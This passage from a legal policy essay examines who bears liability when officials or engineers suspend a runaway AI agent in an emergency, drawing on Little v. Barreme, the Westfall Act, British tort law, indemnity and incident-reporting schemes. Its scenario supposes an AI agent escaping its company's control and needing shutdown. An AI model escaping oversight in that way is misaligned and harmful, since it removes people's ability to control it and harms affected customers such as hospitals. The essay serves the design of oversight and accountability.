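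Together, these rules suggest a workable way to divide responsibility. The people who set the purpose answer for the harm they agreed to accept, the limits they left out, the training of the person on shift and the warnings they ignored. The person who acted answers for the means she chose, keeping within the law and giving an honest account. A leader who put an untrained person on the roster could still share the blame for that person's bad choice of means.

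### Captain Little and the *Flying Fish*

Liability for damages is separate from moral responsibility. George Little, who commanded the American frigate *Boston* during an undeclared naval war with France, was held liable for damages for following his instructions. Congress had banned trade with France and authorized the President to order captains to seize American ships bound *to* French ports. The Secretary of the Navy sent captains a copy of the law, with a letter telling them not to let American ships escape if they were sailing "to or from" French ports under foreign papers.

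On 2 December 1799 Little captured the *Flying Fish*, which was sailing from Jérémie, a port in what is now Haiti, to the Danish island of St Thomas. The ship turned out to be Danish. The trial judge returned her but refused damages, because Little had good reason to suspect that she was American. An appeal court disagreed, because she had been leaving a French port and Little could not lawfully have seized her even if she had been American.

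In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first wanted to excuse Captain Little. Military officers have to obey orders, and he had thought the ship's owner should claim from the government instead. His colleagues changed his mind. He wrote that the President's instructions "cannot change the nature of the transaction, or legalize an act" that would otherwise have been a trespass, so Little had to pay the owner damages.

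Marshall also accepted that the executive's reading would make the law work much better, since ships could easily evade a ban that covered only one direction of travel. Little lost even though he had a written order from a cabinet member, and that order served the statute's purpose better than the statute's own words did. An official who has only an intent statement has a weaker excuse than Little, because no one has ordered him to do anything.

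Congress eventually covered Little's loss through a law of 17 January 1807, which directed the Treasury to pay his damages, interest and charges (U.S. Congress, *Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*). Before the Civil War, officers often petitioned Congress for such relief, and Pfander and Hunt (2010), in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, found that Congress granted it fairly routinely. After the courts decided whether an officer had broken the law, Congress decided whether he deserved to be repaid.

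### What protects an American official now

Congress has since reversed the position for most claims. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, part of *Title 28* of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can certify that a federal employee was acting within the scope of his job, and the United States then replaces him as the defendant. If the Attorney General refuses, the employee can ask the court to certify it. The Federal Register (2003) describes the employee's immunity as covering all common-law torts, which are civil wrongs defined by judges, such as negligence and trespass.

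The agency's duty officer would therefore probably not have to pay the AI company damages for disconnecting its servers, even if he had no power to do so. Courts decide whether an act was within the scope of employment mainly by asking whether the employee was doing the kind of work he was hired to do, for his employer's benefit, and an unlawful act can meet that test.

The company would probably recover nothing from the government either, because the United States has its own defences when it replaces the official as defendant. One excludes claims for interference with contract rights, which is how a company would naturally describe an order that made its provider cut it off. Another, the discretionary-function exception, excludes claims based on an official's use of discretion, even if the official abused it.

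Judges disagree about how much carelessness the discretionary-function exception covers. In 2017 FBI agents followed a satellite navigation device to the wrong house in suburban Atlanta, where they set off a stun grenade and held a family at gunpoint. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the family's suit to continue and told the lower court to reconsider whether the exception applied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025). Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, doubted that it did, because she thought Congress meant it to protect policy judgements. Her reasoning might protect an official's decision to disconnect servers in an emergency but not his misreading of a server's address.

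The Westfall Act does not cover claims that an official violated the Constitution, or claims under a statute that lets people sue officials personally. Qualified immunity protects an official from constitutional claims unless he violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about. No court has ruled on an order to disconnect a runaway AI agent, so a company would struggle to show that its rights were clearly established. Since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), courts have also been very reluctant to let people sue federal officers over new kinds of constitutional violation.

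These rules protect the official's savings, but his agency can still dismiss him, a committee can question him in public, and a prosecutor can charge him if he committed a crime.

### British civil servants and company staff

British law starts closer to Little's position. A civil servant who commits a tort is personally liable, though since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 the injured person can also sue the government. By long practice, the government conducts the defence and pays the damages for staff who acted honestly in the course of their work. The official depends on the department's willingness to do this, and it can refuse if he was reckless or dishonest. English law also recognizes the tort of misfeasance in public office, which covers an official who knows he has no power to act, or doesn't care whether he does, and knows he will probably cause harm. An officer who bluffs a cloud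 provider's night manager by claiming a power he knows he lacks comes uncomfortably close to committing this tort.

The company's engineer has no general immunity, but customers have little reason to sue her when they can sue her employer, which has more money. If they did sue her, her protection would depend largely on where she works. A California statute makes employers cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs or obeying directions, unless the employee believed the directions were unlawful. Delaware company law allows a company to indemnify an ordinary employee who acted in good faith but doesn't require it, so outside California she may need her contract to promise indemnity. Insurance for directors and officers often excludes engineers or covers them only when they are sued alongside an executive.

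Employees in England also risk being sued by their own employer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that an employer could recover damages from a lorry driver whose carelessness had cost it money. Insurers later agreed not to use the ruling unless the employee had colluded or committed wilful misconduct, but that agreement is voluntary.

An indemnity can't spare the engineer a prison sentence or give her back her job. The company could close most of these gaps with a one-page agreement to pay her legal costs and any damages, and not to dismiss her, if she makes a reasonable emergency suspension. The agreement would cost little, because the suits are unlikely, and she would learn more from it about what her leaders want than from most intent statements.

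### Trading protection for disclosure

Unconditional protection would also shelter people who act recklessly or hide what they did. Several existing systems reduce that danger by making protection conditional, usually on a prompt and honest account from the person who acted.

| Arrangement | Problem it solves | Who might abuse it | Existing system that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the act within hours | Seniors and those affected learn of it too late to limit the harm | The person who acted, by sending a notice too vague to be useful | Departures from technical specifications at American nuclear plants |
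| Expiry unless a superior confirms | A temporary measure becomes permanent by default | Superiors, by letting it lapse so that they never have to decide | Emergency wiretaps in the United States, which need a judge's approval |
| Record made at the time | Memories fade and reviewers know the outcome | The person keeping the record, by writing it to look good later | Custody records in English police stations |
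| Independent review | Organizations judge themselves kindly | Whoever chooses the reviewers or limits their questions | Accident investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board |
| Protection for reasonable mistakes but not concealment | Honest people wait because they fear punishment | Reckless people who confess quickly to escape the consequences | The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American pilots |

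The 1968 statute that did not let Sol Lindenbaum approve wiretap applications also contains an emergency rule. A senior Justice Department official can designate investigators in advance to start a tap without a court order in an emergency, such as an immediate danger of death. The investigators must apply to a judge within 48 hours of starting. If the judge refuses, they must stop, and the law treats what they heard as unlawfully obtained.

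An AI rule would have to treat expiry more carefully. When a wiretap ends, the police lose some evidence, but if a shutdown order lapses at eight in the morning because the director is on an aeroplane, the agent may start running again. The decision should therefore pass to a named deputy before the order ends. The officer's protection should not lapse with the order, or he would lose it whenever a nervous director declined to sign. Expiry cannot undo the engineer's disclosure to the agency. At most, a rule could make the agency delete whatever it turned out not to need.

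A first report should be short enough for someone to send while still dealing with the emergency. It needs to cover what she did, when, on what evidence and whom it affects, and she can correct it later. A company might treat this report as complete and say nothing more for weeks, so the rule should also require a fuller account within days.

Brereton found that the task group had a full system of operational reports, but staff routinely embellished them to avoid questions from higher up, and sometimes fabricated them. A record is more reliable if the person who acted cannot edit it, as with a recorded telephone line or an automatic log. As another safeguard, English police law requires a custody officer to write down the grounds for detaining someone, normally in that person's presence. The duty officer could likewise state his reasons and his legal authority, or his lack of it, to the night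 manager on a recorded line, which would make it much harder to bluff her.

American law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, so that investigators can concentrate on causes. An AI incident board could work under the same rule, as long as the companies and agencies it reviews did not choose its members or its questions. After the attack on Hugging Face, such a board could have asked about the warning in May, which fell outside the week that OpenAI let its external investigators examine.

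Of the five schemes, the pilots' most clearly exchanges protection for reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine a pilot or suspend his licence for a violation that he reports to NASA within ten days. The scheme excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. An AI company could not exclude deliberate acts, because the engineer suspends the model on purpose. It would have to protect intentional acts that were reasonable on the facts she had, which is closer to the nuclear rule. It would also have to remove the protection if she deleted logs, lied to the person she was directing or held back her report. Prompt reporting should be necessary for protection but not sufficient, because otherwise a reckless engineer could gain immunity just by reporting quickly.

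The same conditions should apply to leaders. If a chief executive edits the account of an incident before it reaches the authorities, an engineer who told the truth should not lose her protection because the company's report was false.

### Paying the people who were harmed

Every protection for the person who acts can leave someone else with a loss. The Institute for Justice's *Barriers to Holding Federal Agents Accountable* explains that most people harmed by a federal employee cannot sue the United States unless the Federal Tort Claims Act, the 1946 law that allows some suits against the government, gives them a claim. Even then they can seek only money, not a court order to stop the government's conduct. *Federal Tort Liability After Egbert v. Boule*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, describes a cleaner who said that a senior official had choked her at work and had no remedy against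 either the official or the government. A hospital that lost its appointment system because of a mistaken order might also have no remedy. It would also lose the chance of a ruling that the order was unlawful, which may matter to it as much as the money.

The best reply is that compensation and personal punishment are separate questions. The owner of the *Flying Fish* won a public ruling and damages, and Congress spared the captain the cost. But he had to wait nearly three years after the ruling and rely on legislators' goodwill. A statute could separate the two automatically by giving the injured person a claim against the government and the official a defence. In 1976 Congress did something similar for private parties when it arranged for people injured by the national swine flu vaccination programme to sue the United States instead of the companies and staff who supplied and gave the vaccine.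 The night manager who disconnects a customer at an official's request would be a good candidate for similar protection.

The Harvard article instead argues that courts have misread the Westfall Act, and that it protects employees only from the kinds of claim for which the government has accepted liability. On that reading, victims could sue officers personally over other claims. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Has Made It Difficult to Sue Immigration Agents* reports that Judge Justin Walker raised a similar possibility in 2023. The American Constitution Society (2026) has asked Congress to let people sue federal officials for constitutional violations, as they can already sue state officials.

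These changes would help many people who now have no remedy, but the Harvard proposal would be hard on a duty officer. The government has not accepted liability for interference with contract, so the AI company could sue him personally over the servers. He would be in Captain Little's position, with no assurance that Congress would repay him. Congress could avoid this by making the government liable for emergency orders against AI systems, including for interference with contract, and keeping the official immune unless he acted dishonestly or recklessly.

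Taxpayers would then pay for officials' mistakes, and critics could fairly say that an agency that loses nothing will be careless. Congress could instead take the money from the agency's own budget, which would give the director a reason to train her duty officers and write clear limits, but might also make her reluctant to delegate at all. A reasonable compromise would be a fund that pays the injured person at once and recovers part of the money from the agency after an independent review.

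Legislators would also have to decide who deserves payment. The Tort Claims Act bars claims for damage caused by a federal quarantine, so Congress has already left people to bear their own losses from one kind of emergency containment. That is easier to defend when the losses fall on the company whose agent escaped than when they fall on a hospital that only shared the company's servers. Even without a statute, an AI company can promise in its contracts to compensate customers whose service it suspends over a false alarm. The engineer would then know that the hospital will be paid, and the hospital would have less reason to demand her dismissal.
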